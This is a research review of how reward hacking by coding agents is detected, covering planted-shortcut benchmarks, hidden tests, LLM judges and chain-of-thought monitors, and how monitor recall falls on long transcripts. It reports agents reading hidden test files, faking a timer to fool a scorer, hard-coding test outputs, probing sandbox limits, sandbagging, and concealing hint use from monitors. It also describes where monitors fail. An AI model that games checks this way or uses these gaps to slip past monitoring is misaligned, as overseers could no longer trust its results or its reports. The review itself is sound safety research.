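Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list every loophole in advance. The same models, apart from Gemini, cheated on at most 2% of a sample of EvilGenie problems, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

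The logs reliably show that an agent opened a file, but they are weaker evidence that it cheated. The folder's README explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. That counts as a hack in the first column, though a careful reviewer might excuse it. GLM-5.2 is harder to excuse because it was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the scripts inside might still be allowed.

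Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in data instead of files. Their agents had to build models that predict a target from 50 numerical features, and to get the best possible score on a public test set. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the target is

y = β·x + b_e + noise

where β·x is the part that the features *x* predict and b_e is a fixed offset for entity *e*. The same entities appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can average an entity's known targets and get an excellent score. A held-out test set contains only new entities, for which this doesn't work. In a second task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data. In a third, the labels are coin flips, and the honest course is to report that there is nothing to learn.

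Seven agents did 180 runs each. Two language models judged every run from the code, the log of file accesses, and recomputed scores on both test sets. On average, they labeled 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates were 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. A rule against relying on leaks, duplicates or overlapping entities reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

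These rates depend on the judges' broad definition of reward hacking, which covered any solution with the telltale gap between public and held-out scores, even clean code produced by ordinary optimization. Averaging a customer's past purchases is also a good way to predict the next one when the same customers come back, so the 57.1% probably includes some agents that simply modeled the data they had. The 54.0% is more troubling because those agents had a rule against the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs and submitted the result anyway.

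### Whether planted shortcuts are too artificial

One objection is that real projects rarely contain a folder of answers, and an agent may behave differently when it finds one. It may open the folder simply while exploring the project, or avoid it as a possible trap.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) introduced the method with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They reply that real deployments are also full of stray files and vague instructions. To the objection that models may just be curious, they respond that models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. They also found that when models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer in a hidden file, those that had looked once almost always looked again. They concede that they can't always tell whether a hack is intentional. Prasad and colleagues reply that their shortcuts are optional,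 and that agents ignored them in 42.9% of runs. They aimed to measure how readily agents cheat when they can, not to reproduce every way of cheating in real research.

These replies answer the objection about curiosity better than the one about artificiality. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues tried more realistic setups. They found no clear cheating when agents worked on pretraining a language model, even after they told the agents that funding depended on the results. In a separate setup, where agents worked on further training existing models, the agents cheated in four of five runs once the researchers removed the rules against specific cheats. Cheating rates measured with planted shortcuts therefore can't be applied to ordinary work. Planted shortcuts are more useful for comparing instructions or checking other detectors, because the evaluator knows which runs touched the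 bait.

### Attempts that leave no mark on the result

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for cheating where it couldn't succeed. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed every later version from the project history, blocked the network, and made the files read-only. Nine models attempted each task three times. The analysis then sorted their commands into three levels of severity:

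- *Low:* looking for later versions of the project through ordinary Git commands or the network.
- *High:* searching Git's internal storage for deleted versions that might contain the fix.
- *Critical:* searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 tried at least one of these, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Opus 4.8's only matches were package queries on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. No model tried any when asked to correct an email address in a file header or add a file type to a list. On one LLM task with highly variable results, seven of the eight models other than Opus 4.8 did.

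Gui measures a task's difficulty by how much its reward varied between attempts, because a model solves tasks at the edge of its ability only some of the time. This isn't the same as how long a task takes a human, and all 20 tasks were chosen to be challenging. But two other studies had similar results. Agents opened the planted files in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench more often on tasks that took models longer to solve honestly, and in the earlier experiments with games, models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. If longer tasks are also harder for the agent, the true rate of cheating should rise with length.

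Hidden tests, score checks and code review would have found none of the attempts in Gui's study, because the attempts didn't recover or change anything. They were visible only in the commands the agent ran. But matching commands is also difficult, because the same command can be critical or routine depending on why the agent runs it. Listing the system's libraries, for example, counts as critical when the agent is hunting for an answer and as routine when it is fixing a build.

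### What length does to these checks

A file watcher works the same way at every step, and a hidden test takes no longer after a long run than after a short one. For the cheats they cover, these checks avoid the problem that a single bad step can be hard to find in a long transcript.

However, they cover only the cheats that someone anticipated. Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because an agent that exploits some other flaw in a task counts as honest. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models were told to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Many tasks had several, so blocking one left others open.

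These checks have lower recall on longer tasks if a smaller share of the cheating there takes a form that the designers anticipated. Nobody seems to have measured this share, but it could well be smaller on long tasks, because a bigger project with more tools offers more ways to cheat than its designers can list.

Checks of the final state also miss temporary edits, such as when an agent changes a test, learns something from the result and restores the original. *BenchShield*, another study of agent benchmarks, found that exploits tend to emerge in the middle of a run. A copied fix can also look identical to one the agent worked out itself. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* now requires transcripts for all passing runs and gives a zero to runs in which the agent found the solution online.

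Planted files can also produce more false alarms in longer runs. An honest agent that searches every file in its working folder for a word will open them, and the watchers will log the access.

### Whether tests cover less of a larger task

Hidden tests can catch a cheat only if they run the code it affects. No one appears to have directly measured whether test coverage is lower for tasks that take people longer, but there is some indirect evidence from code size.

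In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 systems from scratch, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. The number of tests hardly changes with system size. The smallest systems average 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, and the largest average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. Visible tests per thousand lines therefore drop from about 10 to about 1, and hidden tests from about 20 to about 2. This drop reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, and tests per line only roughly measures coverage, but writing nine times as many tests for a system nine times as large would be a lot of work for anyone.

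The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the code. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare. In one, Codex built a "compiler" that looked up each test program in a 2,900-line table of stored outputs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but failed together. In one such case, a database passed all the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a deliberate exploit.

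This makes hidden tests harder to interpret on large tasks. In EvilGenie, every honest solution that the hidden tests flagged had failed only one test, so a large gap was a fairly good sign of cheating. In SpecBench, poor design alone could produce a 65-point gap. A detector that treats every such gap as reward hacking will raise more false alarms as systems grow, and someone will have to read the code to tell them from real cheating.

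Benchmark designers can add tests. Tasks in *LoLBench* (2026) involve changing about 5,500 lines on average, and Peng, Wu and colleagues warn that the original tests may check only part of the required behavior. They wrote extra tests wherever the originals ran less than half of the solution's code, and more to reject deliberately broken solutions. Small tasks can have weak tests too. The typical fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 25 lines, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an estimate that 7.8% of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests were wrong. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened those tests, they rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed, or about 20%. Stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they demanded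 details specific to the reference solution.

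## How accurate judges and chain-of-thought monitors are

A judge is a language model that reads a run's transcript and decides whether the agent cheated. Unlike a test audit, it can use the surrounding steps to work out why the agent ran a command, and it can catch failed attempts to cheat that did not affect the result. A chain-of-thought monitor is a judge that also reads the agent's reasoning. In tests, some judges have separated cheating runs from honest ones almost perfectly, while one did worse than chance.

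### Prompting and calibrating a judge

METR published its judge's prompt along with MALT, a collection of labeled transcripts. In the prompt, METR asks the judge whether the agent is exploiting the scoring system or the environment instead of doing the task in the intended spirit. The prompt lists examples of cheating, such as changing the scoring script, rewriting tests, or skipping the computation that the task requires. It excludes approximations that the instructions allow and new tests added alongside the existing ones. The judge gives a reason and a score from 0 to 10.

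METR splits each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages with every chunk, so the judge always has the task description. But if the steps of a cheat fall into different chunks, the judge never processes them together.

To calibrate a judge, an evaluator runs it on transcripts known to be honest and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them score above it. The evaluator then measures recall on known cheating runs at that threshold. METR chose a 5% false positive rate because its staff could review about that share of runs during an evaluation. METR found that most judges rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which can make the threshold hard to set precisely. Averaging several yes-or-no votes cost more and worked no better in early tests.

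Without calibration, judges can have very different false-positive rates at the same threshold. Quan and colleagues asked six models for the probability of cheating and applied a 50% threshold to each. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest transcripts, while GPT-5 Nano, which gave consistently higher scores, wrongly flagged 35.3%.

### Spontaneous cheating in METR's runs

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR found cheating in them by investigating anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having language models classify transcripts. People reviewed every case before adding it to the dataset. This produced 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking, 44 of them from o3. For comparison, people also read 1,014 runs and confirmed that they were benign.

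On the reviewed runs, the best judge, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96. At a 5% false positive rate, the best recall was 87%. With about 100 cases, sampling error alone means the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. METR put little effort into improving the prompt, so a better prompt might improve these results.

Some of the hacks that judges missed were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster replaced the system clock with one that made elapsed time look a thousand times shorter, and explained in a code comment that this was meant for the scorer. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as judge, gave the run a score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations". METR's judges also failed to flag a few obvious cases that staff found by other means.

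The comparison was also somewhat easier than real monitoring, since METR left out runs with other odd behavior, such as giving up early or deliberately underperforming. When METR put them back, accuracy fell because judges often mistook these runs for reward hacking.

### Repository tasks and contest problems

The tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contradict the instructions, so any run that passes the tests must have violated the instructions. Since researchers don't have to search for cheating, they can measure recall without the verification bias described earlier, but only for cheating that succeeded.

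The researchers collected 193 passing transcripts on contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 2,371 on repository tasks from SWE-bench. They gave two judges the same prompt for both sets. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–50% on repository tasks. The researchers attribute the misses to more sophisticated cheating and conclude that simple judges may not be enough for complex tasks that span many files.

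The false positive rate is less certain. The researchers also ran the judges on passing transcripts from the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the tests and instructions agree. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found that most showed real cheating, such as altered tests or special-cased inputs. The share flagged is therefore only an upper limit on the false positive rate.

A test that contradicts the instructions may also provoke cheating that is unusually hard to recognize. An agent that changes a function to pass such a test can appear to be fixing a bug, unless the judge compares the change closely with the instructions. This comparison is harder in a repository, where the relevant change may be a few lines among many files, than in a contest problem, where the instructions and the solution are both short.

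### The Patronus TRACE benchmark

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), of Patronus AI, introduced TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. This report calls it Patronus TRACE because an unrelated detection method discussed below is also called TRACE. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, 268 with cheating and 249 without, averaging 26 messages each. The researchers told it to make the cheating emerge gradually and to write honest runs that took some thought to recognize as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%.

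The benchmark's "detection rate" is easy to misread as recall. It is actually a macro F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting cheating and one for spotting honest runs. With this mix of transcripts, guessing by coin flip would score about 50%, and a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33%.

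The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time. A judge with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about one cheat in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but scored lower than GPT-5.2 because it missed almost all the cheating, including the kinds it had written itself.

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each judge and found three common reasons for missed cases:

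- The user in the transcript had accepted the work, and the judge took this as permission.
- The agent had been open about its shortcut, and the judge took candor as a sign of honesty.
- The judge noticed a hollow or degenerate solution but put it down to poor engineering.

Some of these are arguably disagreements about what counts as cheating. If a user asks for a slow test to pass, the agent raises the time limit, and the user is happy, a careful reviewer could agree with the judge. But a user who doesn't understand the change hasn't really agreed to it, and users often don't read everything in long projects.

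The judges were better at naming mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, than ones that depended on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. They also did better when they read transcripts in groups and could compare them, with GPT-5.2's score rising from 45% to 63%. Judges generally identified the type of cheating more accurately when most transcripts in the group contained no cheating. An evaluator with many runs of the same task could group transcripts this way, though ten long ones may not fit in a judge's context window.

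The prompt probably also contributed to the low scores. Quan and colleagues tested much cheaper models on the same 517 Patronus transcripts plus 419 from METR, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 82.5% of the combined set correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on METR's transcripts, it must have classified at least 68% of Patronus's correctly. GPT-5.2's macro F1 of 45% corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 57%, if the mix of hacked and clean transcripts is the same. It seems unlikely that the cheaper model did better because it understands code better than GPT-5.2.

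### A judge that did worse than chance

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest result. It presents a system for recording how an agent's actions affect its score. To test how much these records help, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 only the task description, the transcript and the final result. It labeled 36.4% of runs correctly. On a majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

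Its recall was therefore 35%, well below its false positive rate. This gives the straight-line formula for detected rates a negative slope, so the judge would flag 62.5% of runs from an agent that never cheated and only 35% from one that always did. The sample was small, apparently 40 runs of each kind, but a coin flip would do this badly only about 1% of the time. The runs came from 26 tasks, so a few confusing tasks could have affected many of the answers.

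Zheng and colleagues conclude, partly convincingly, that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough information. A transcript may show an agent editing a file without showing whether the scorer read that file. In one theorem-proving run, the agent tried to tamper with stored build files but gave up, and those edits never reached the scorer. It got full marks through a different exploit, a setting in its submission that turned off part of the proof checker. The people who labeled the runs could consult the scorer's code and outcome records.

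However, a judge that lacks information should end up guessing, which gives about 50%. A judge that does worse must have relied on misleading cues or defined cheating differently from the labelers. Zheng and colleagues observe that benchmarks disagree about whether to count failed attempts, minor rule violations, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. They label attempts as cheating, and a judge without that rule could easily excuse them.

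With the extra records, their system was right 96% of the time, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The figure leaves out 18 of 144 cases in which the system declined to give a verdict. Counting those as failures lowers it to 84%. The 84% figure also includes 34 runs of the tasks' own reference solutions, which are presumably easy to clear. Among the other 110 cases, the system was right in 79%. That is still far better than the judge did, which suggests that records from outside the transcript are useful.

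### What visible reasoning adds

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured how much less accurately a judge detects reward hacking when it can't see the agent's reasoning. They told three models to pass the tests of command-line tasks without solving the tasks as intended, and collected 3,632 successful cheats. GPT-5.4 then scored three versions of each transcript: the original, a sanitized version in which a language model had rewritten the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and a stripped version with only the agent's actions and their outputs. The honest comparison group was 2,352 runs by agents that weren't told to cheat.

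| Version | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Sanitized reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| No reasoning | 0.92 | 44% |

Stripping the reasoning barely changed AUROC but cut recall at a usable false positive rate by almost half. Detection suffered most for cheats by Gemini 3.1 Pro and least for those by GPT-5.4, so how much the reasoning helps also depends on the agent.

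The fall from 82% to 44% probably overstates how much reasoning helps the judge. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* notes that the original transcripts still contained the prompt telling the agent to cheat, which reveals the cheating, while the other two versions left it out. The drop from 62% to 44% is a better guide to the value of ordinary reasoning, though an agent that cheated on its own initiative might mention its plans more than the sanitized text does. Bercovich and colleagues also used one set of scores for the honest runs in all three comparisons, so those runs always kept their reasoning. If removing it would have raised or lowered their suspicion scores, the threshold for 5% false positives would have moved, and recall would have changed too.

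Other tests found smaller or mixed effects. In MALT, hiding the reasoning had little effect on how well reward hacking was detected. METR suggests that this kind of cheating usually shows up in the agent's code, but it had few cheating runs with visible reasoning to compare, and none of o3's 44 cases included visible reasoning. Hiding the reasoning did make it harder to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where a wrong answer may look like an honest mistake.

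Quan and colleagues found that the effect of removing the agent's reasoning from transcripts depends on the judge. Removing it lowered Qwen Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 and left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816. On a larger set of transcripts, removing it raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. A weak judge may be persuaded by an agent's account of its own work, or lose track of the actions in the text. All three judges did much worse when they saw only the reasoning, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66.

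A detector can also depend too heavily on the agent's reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a small model, with about 14 million parameters, on the sanitized Terminal Wrench transcripts and similar honest ones. It caught 83% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 in a rerun on a subset of the same test runs. Without the reasoning, the small model's recall dropped to 9%. A version trained on actions alone reached 23%. When another model reworded the reasoning of 30 cheating runs in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged, the small model missed seven of them.

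### Cheating that the reasoning never mentions

An agent can cheat without writing anything incriminating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call this implicit reward hacking. They trained small models on math problems in which the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In one problem, with the ID 24, a model had to count the irregular triangles that the corners of a cube can form. It got −20, noted that this was clearly wrong, and then asserted that the answer was 24. To a reader who hasn't noticed the ID, this looks like a clumsy but honest correction.

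Their detection method, Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, is the other TRACE. It rests on the idea that taking a shortcut needs less reasoning than solving the problem, however long the written reasoning is. The method works as follows:

1. Cut off the model's reasoning after a certain percentage of its length.
2. Force the model to answer immediately. For math problems, do this five times.
3. Calculate the average reward for those answers, using the same flawed scorer as in training.
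4. Repeat at other cutoffs and plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

The score is the area under this curve. If *R(x)* is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction *x* of its reasoning, then

score = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

A model that can give the rewarded answer after 10% of its reasoning scores about 0.9, while one that needs 90% scores about 0.1. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores above the same model's average before training, assuming the model wasn't cheating then.

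The researchers compared truncation with chain-of-thought monitors that had 72 billion parameters for math and 32 billion for code. They report F1 gains of over 65% in math and over 30% in coding. In one test that mixed problems with and without a planted answer, truncation reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in math, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In coding, truncation reached about 0.6, and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The labels were reliable because the researchers could replace the planted answer with a wrong one and check whether the model still succeeded.

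The larger monitor caught the cheating much more often when Wang and colleagues disguised the answer as a calculation, so that the model had to do some work to use it. An exploit that takes planning is harder to carry out without writing the plan down. This is mildly encouraging for long coding runs, where tampering with a scorer may take many steps, though copying an answer from a file takes very few.

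The truncation test would be difficult to apply to long coding-agent runs. The experiments used models that produced a single answer to a math or contest-style coding problem. A coding agent's reasoning is spread among commands that change files, so for each cutoff the evaluator would have to restore the environment to that point and ask the agent to finish early. The evaluator also needs to see the model's full reasoning and be able to interrupt it. If the agent already cheated before training, the threshold would be higher and the test would miss later cheating. And if a task is easy enough to answer without reasoning, an honest model gets the same high score as a cheating one.

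### Whether these figures apply to real runs

Cheating on request may be easier to spot than spontaneous cheating, because the agent has a reason to talk about it. The Terminal Wrench data include runs in which agents were told to cheat but earned no reward by cheating. In the rerun by *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, GPT-5.4 gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. Some of the agents may have tried to cheat and failed, but others solved the task legitimately. The judge seems to have responded strongly to talk of cheating, which may be absent when an agent cheats unprompted.

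Requested cheating isn't always easier to detect, though. Patronus told its generator to be subtle, whereas the agent that slowed METR's clock labeled the trick in its own code. METR's cases are better evidence on this point because all 103 were spontaneous.

These results are weaker evidence about cheating that nobody noticed, since METR's searches probably favored cases that are also easy for a judge to catch. The recall that Gabor and colleagues measured for their judge has a similar limitation. MALT also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed honest without a full review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Many of the mislabeled runs may involve something other than reward hacking, but if a fifth of them were cheating, the number of cases would nearly double. METR kept the presumed-honest runs out of its accuracy tests, so they didn't distort the measured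 false positive rate, but the 87% recall doesn't cover any cheating among them.

ImpossibleBench is the strongest test in this respect, because its labels do not depend on anyone noticing a hack. Recall on its repository tasks was at most 50%, so the 87% figure looks optimistic for ordinary coding work.

Neither result isolates the effect of length. ImpossibleBench's repository tasks also differ from its contest problems in the number of files, the ways to cheat, and how much a judge has to know about the project. The same problem affects the lower recall that Quan and colleagues found on multi-turn, tool-using runs from METR and Patronus. The four strongest judges' AUROCs were also lower on those runs, at 0.79–0.90 compared with 0.91–0.98 on other material, while GPT-5 Nano's rose from 0.81 to 0.87.

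The type of cheating alone could account for some of this gap. Those four judges correctly classified 98% to 100% of the examples that tampered with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% of those that manipulated the test environment, such as by altering time limits. There were at most 43 examples of environment manipulation, so the figures are rough. Still, judges would do worse on a set of long runs with more environment manipulation even if length made no difference. Separating the effect of length from that of cheating type requires keeping the cheat the same and changing only the amount of material around it.

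## Experiments on whether longer transcripts are harder to judge

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judge transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly harmful. The models judged the transcripts both in their original form and with 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work added before the harmful action. They missed the action 2 to 30 times more often in the longer versions. Coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000, so Martin and Roger think those tests probably overestimate how well monitors work.

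These multiples apply to misses, so their effect on recall depends on the judge's original miss rate. Doubling a miss rate of 20% lowers recall from 80% to 60%. A 30-fold increase is possible only if the judge originally missed no more than one case in 30. An increase from 1% to 30% leaves recall at 70%, while an increase from 3% to 90% leaves it at 10%.

The experiment is good evidence that length alone can lower recall, because the harmful actions were identical in both versions. It supports the idea that extra material dilutes the evidence, although a language model doesn't literally average over steps.

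It's less clear how much of the drop is a loss of ability. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, and Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt to keep false positives below 2% on clean transcripts, without measuring the rate precisely. A judge might flag long transcripts less often whether or not they are harmful. In that case its false positive rate would fall too, and a lower threshold for flagging could recover some of the missed cases. If the judge can no longer tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, changing the threshold won't help.

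In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested language models on deliberately simple tasks, much easier than judging a transcript, such as copying out a series of repeated words. Performance still fell as the input grew, often unevenly.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested models that judge the quality of agents' work. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that read two transcripts together and chose the better one, probably because this doubled the text. When length was measured in turns instead, accuracy was highest for medium-length transcripts, and very short ones were also hard to judge.

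The effect of length also varies a lot between models. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked seven models to detect leaks of one customer's data into another customer's session. Each model saw two runs of the same request and had a rule for comparing them. Average accuracy declined smoothly as the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, but only two models got worse, one of them by 39 points. The other five stayed level or improved. Evaluators therefore have to test the particular model they will use to judge long transcripts.

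Xu also gave the models single transcripts that contained no evidence of whether a leak had occurred. Accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length because the models could only guess. Cheating that leaves no trace in the transcript therefore goes uncounted, whether the run is short or long.

### Honest transcripts that look suspicious

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the judges became suspicious of honest agents. The transcripts showed an agent in a simulated task reading a user's email, working out how much she owed her friends, and paying them. They were typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, and the researchers made versions of more than 50,000 tokens by adding irrelevant email and file searches. They also planted violations, such as paying the wrong person, and paired each bad transcript with an honest one that differed only in the violation. The judges, seven Claude models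 from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5 without seeing the agent's reasoning.

The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the bad transcripts minus the average score of the honest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated the two reasonably well in shorter transcripts, but its gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Part of this result fits the idea that longer runs contain more innocent steps that look odd, but the judges also became worse at telling bad transcripts from honest ones, which a stricter threshold can't fix. If the extra material had only made every transcript look more suspicious, both averages would have risen and the gap would have remained, at least until scores approached the maximum of 5.

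Honest transcripts scored higher than bad ones beyond 30,000 tokens, but this may be due more to filler than to length. For two of the four types of violation, filler made up 10% or less of the text in transcripts of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and about 47% in those of 30,000 to 40,000, so the judges were reading a different mixture of material as well as more of it. The strongest evidence for an effect of length comes from a third type, in which the agent split a prohibited payment into several smaller ones. Sonnet 4.5's gap still collapsed in those transcripts, although filler never exceeded 13% of the text.

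### A measure that falls with length by construction

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how promptly a judge flags rule-breaking. Language models wrote coding transcripts based on real security incidents, each with a marked step where the agent first breaks the rules. GPT-4.1 Mini then read the transcripts one step at a time. A detection counted as timely if the first flag came at the marked step or within the next three.

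Among the transcripts that the judge flagged, the share with timely detections fell from 71% for transcripts of 3 to 8 steps to 47% for those of 15 to 20. The calculation leaves out every violation that the judge missed altogether, so these figures don't show a fall in recall. Even the "long" transcripts were short by the standards of coding agents, which can take hundreds of steps.

Much of the decline probably comes from the fixed window. The marked step and the three after it can make up most of a six-step transcript, but only a fifth of a 20-step one. The researchers chose lengths and starting points for the violations uniformly at random, so it is possible to estimate how often a flag at a random step would count as timely.

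| Transcript length | Judge's timely detections | Flag at a random step | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3–8 steps | 71% | about 56% | 15 points |
| 9–14 steps | 59% | about 33% | 26 points |
| 15–20 steps | 47% | about 22% | 25 points |

On these estimates, the judge beat chance by a wider margin in the longer transcripts. The estimates may be somewhat high, since Felicia and colleagues estimated 24% for random timing on a separate test set. Even so, the fall from 71% to 47% is weak evidence that violations were harder for the judge to recognize.

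It may partly reflect false alarms. A flag before the marked step doesn't count as timely, and longer transcripts tend to have more honest steps before the violation, each of which could trigger a premature flag. The judge wrongly flagged 36% of the honest transcripts in this set. Any effect of length in *StepShield* is therefore better evidence for the accumulation of innocent oddities than for dilution.

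### Where longer transcripts were no harder

A small experiment on sandbagging found a case where recall rose with transcript length. It used 553 transcripts from METR's MALT collection, each at most 150,000 tokens long, and 260 of them contained sandbagging. GPT-4.1 Mini judged each transcript twice, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score used as the final score.

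When the agent sandbagged by refusing to do parts of its task, both methods caught a larger share of cases in longer transcripts. Recall didn't vary with length in this way for other kinds of sandbagging. An agent that refuses repeatedly may leave more evidence for the judge to notice the longer it runs. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the refusals in longer transcripts may instead have been more blatant.

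The type of behavior affected detection much more than length did. In transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, the judge that read everything at once caught about half of the refusals but almost none of the cases in which the agent held back part of a solution. Neither method caught any of the 17 cases in which an agent gave up despite having the resources to continue. Even if length has no effect, a judge will appear to improve with length if the longest transcripts in a collection contain mostly refusals, and to get worse if they contain mostly partial solutions.

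Comparisons of reward hacking between naturally short and naturally long runs have the same problem. Martin and Roger's result deserves more weight mainly because adding filler to the same transcripts avoids it.

In January 2026, METR found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easily monitors catch an agent doing a hidden side task, though it had only six main tasks to compare. Human completion time is a different measure from transcript length.

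### Complex cheating and visible reasoning

There is some evidence that complicated misbehavior is easier to catch when a monitor can read the agent's reasoning. An agent that has to work something out in writing leaves a record of it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this with math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. Each problem came with a clue that gave away the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue.

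Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked the models to solve them immediately, without writing out any steps. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could hardly ever solve that way. It found only three in which a model plausibly used the clue without mentioning it or showing the steps, and thought even those might be mislabeled. The models often failed to mention simpler clues.

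METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, giving it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. The few misses became rarer as the clues got harder, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the study as evidence that monitoring detects more complex reasoning more reliably. But recall was already 99% on clues that needed no written reasoning, so complexity could improve it only slightly.

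The test was also easier than real monitoring in several ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a forceful and rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. The honest solutions came from easier problems, because the models had to solve them unaided. METR acknowledges that the judge may have responded to such differences. However, expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of the clues, and the judge still caught them.

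In a related experiment, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. All the models followed simple hints more often than chance would predict, often without admitting it. The increase in concealed use ranged from 3 percentage points for some models to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the models seldom followed it, and those that did generally wrote the calculation out.

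Models differ in which calculations they need to write out. Most needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A more capable model could therefore cheat without leaving any record where another model would have to plan the cheat in writing. Models usually explained themselves even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot points out that this is a choice that training could change.

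Neither study varied transcript length. They suggest that a longer *cheat* leaves more evidence, but not that a longer *run* does. An agent that spends two days on a project may still cheat just by copying an answer from a file. Longer tasks will be easier to monitor in this respect only if the cheating in them is also more elaborate.

### Repairs for long transcripts

Martin and Roger tried four ways to recover the missed cases:

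- *More frequent checks.* The judge reads the transcript so far at several points during the run, so it has a chance to see a harmful action soon after it happens. More checks caught more cases.
- *Reminders.* Repeating the instruction to look for harmful actions after each tool call helped with obvious violations but not with subtle ones.
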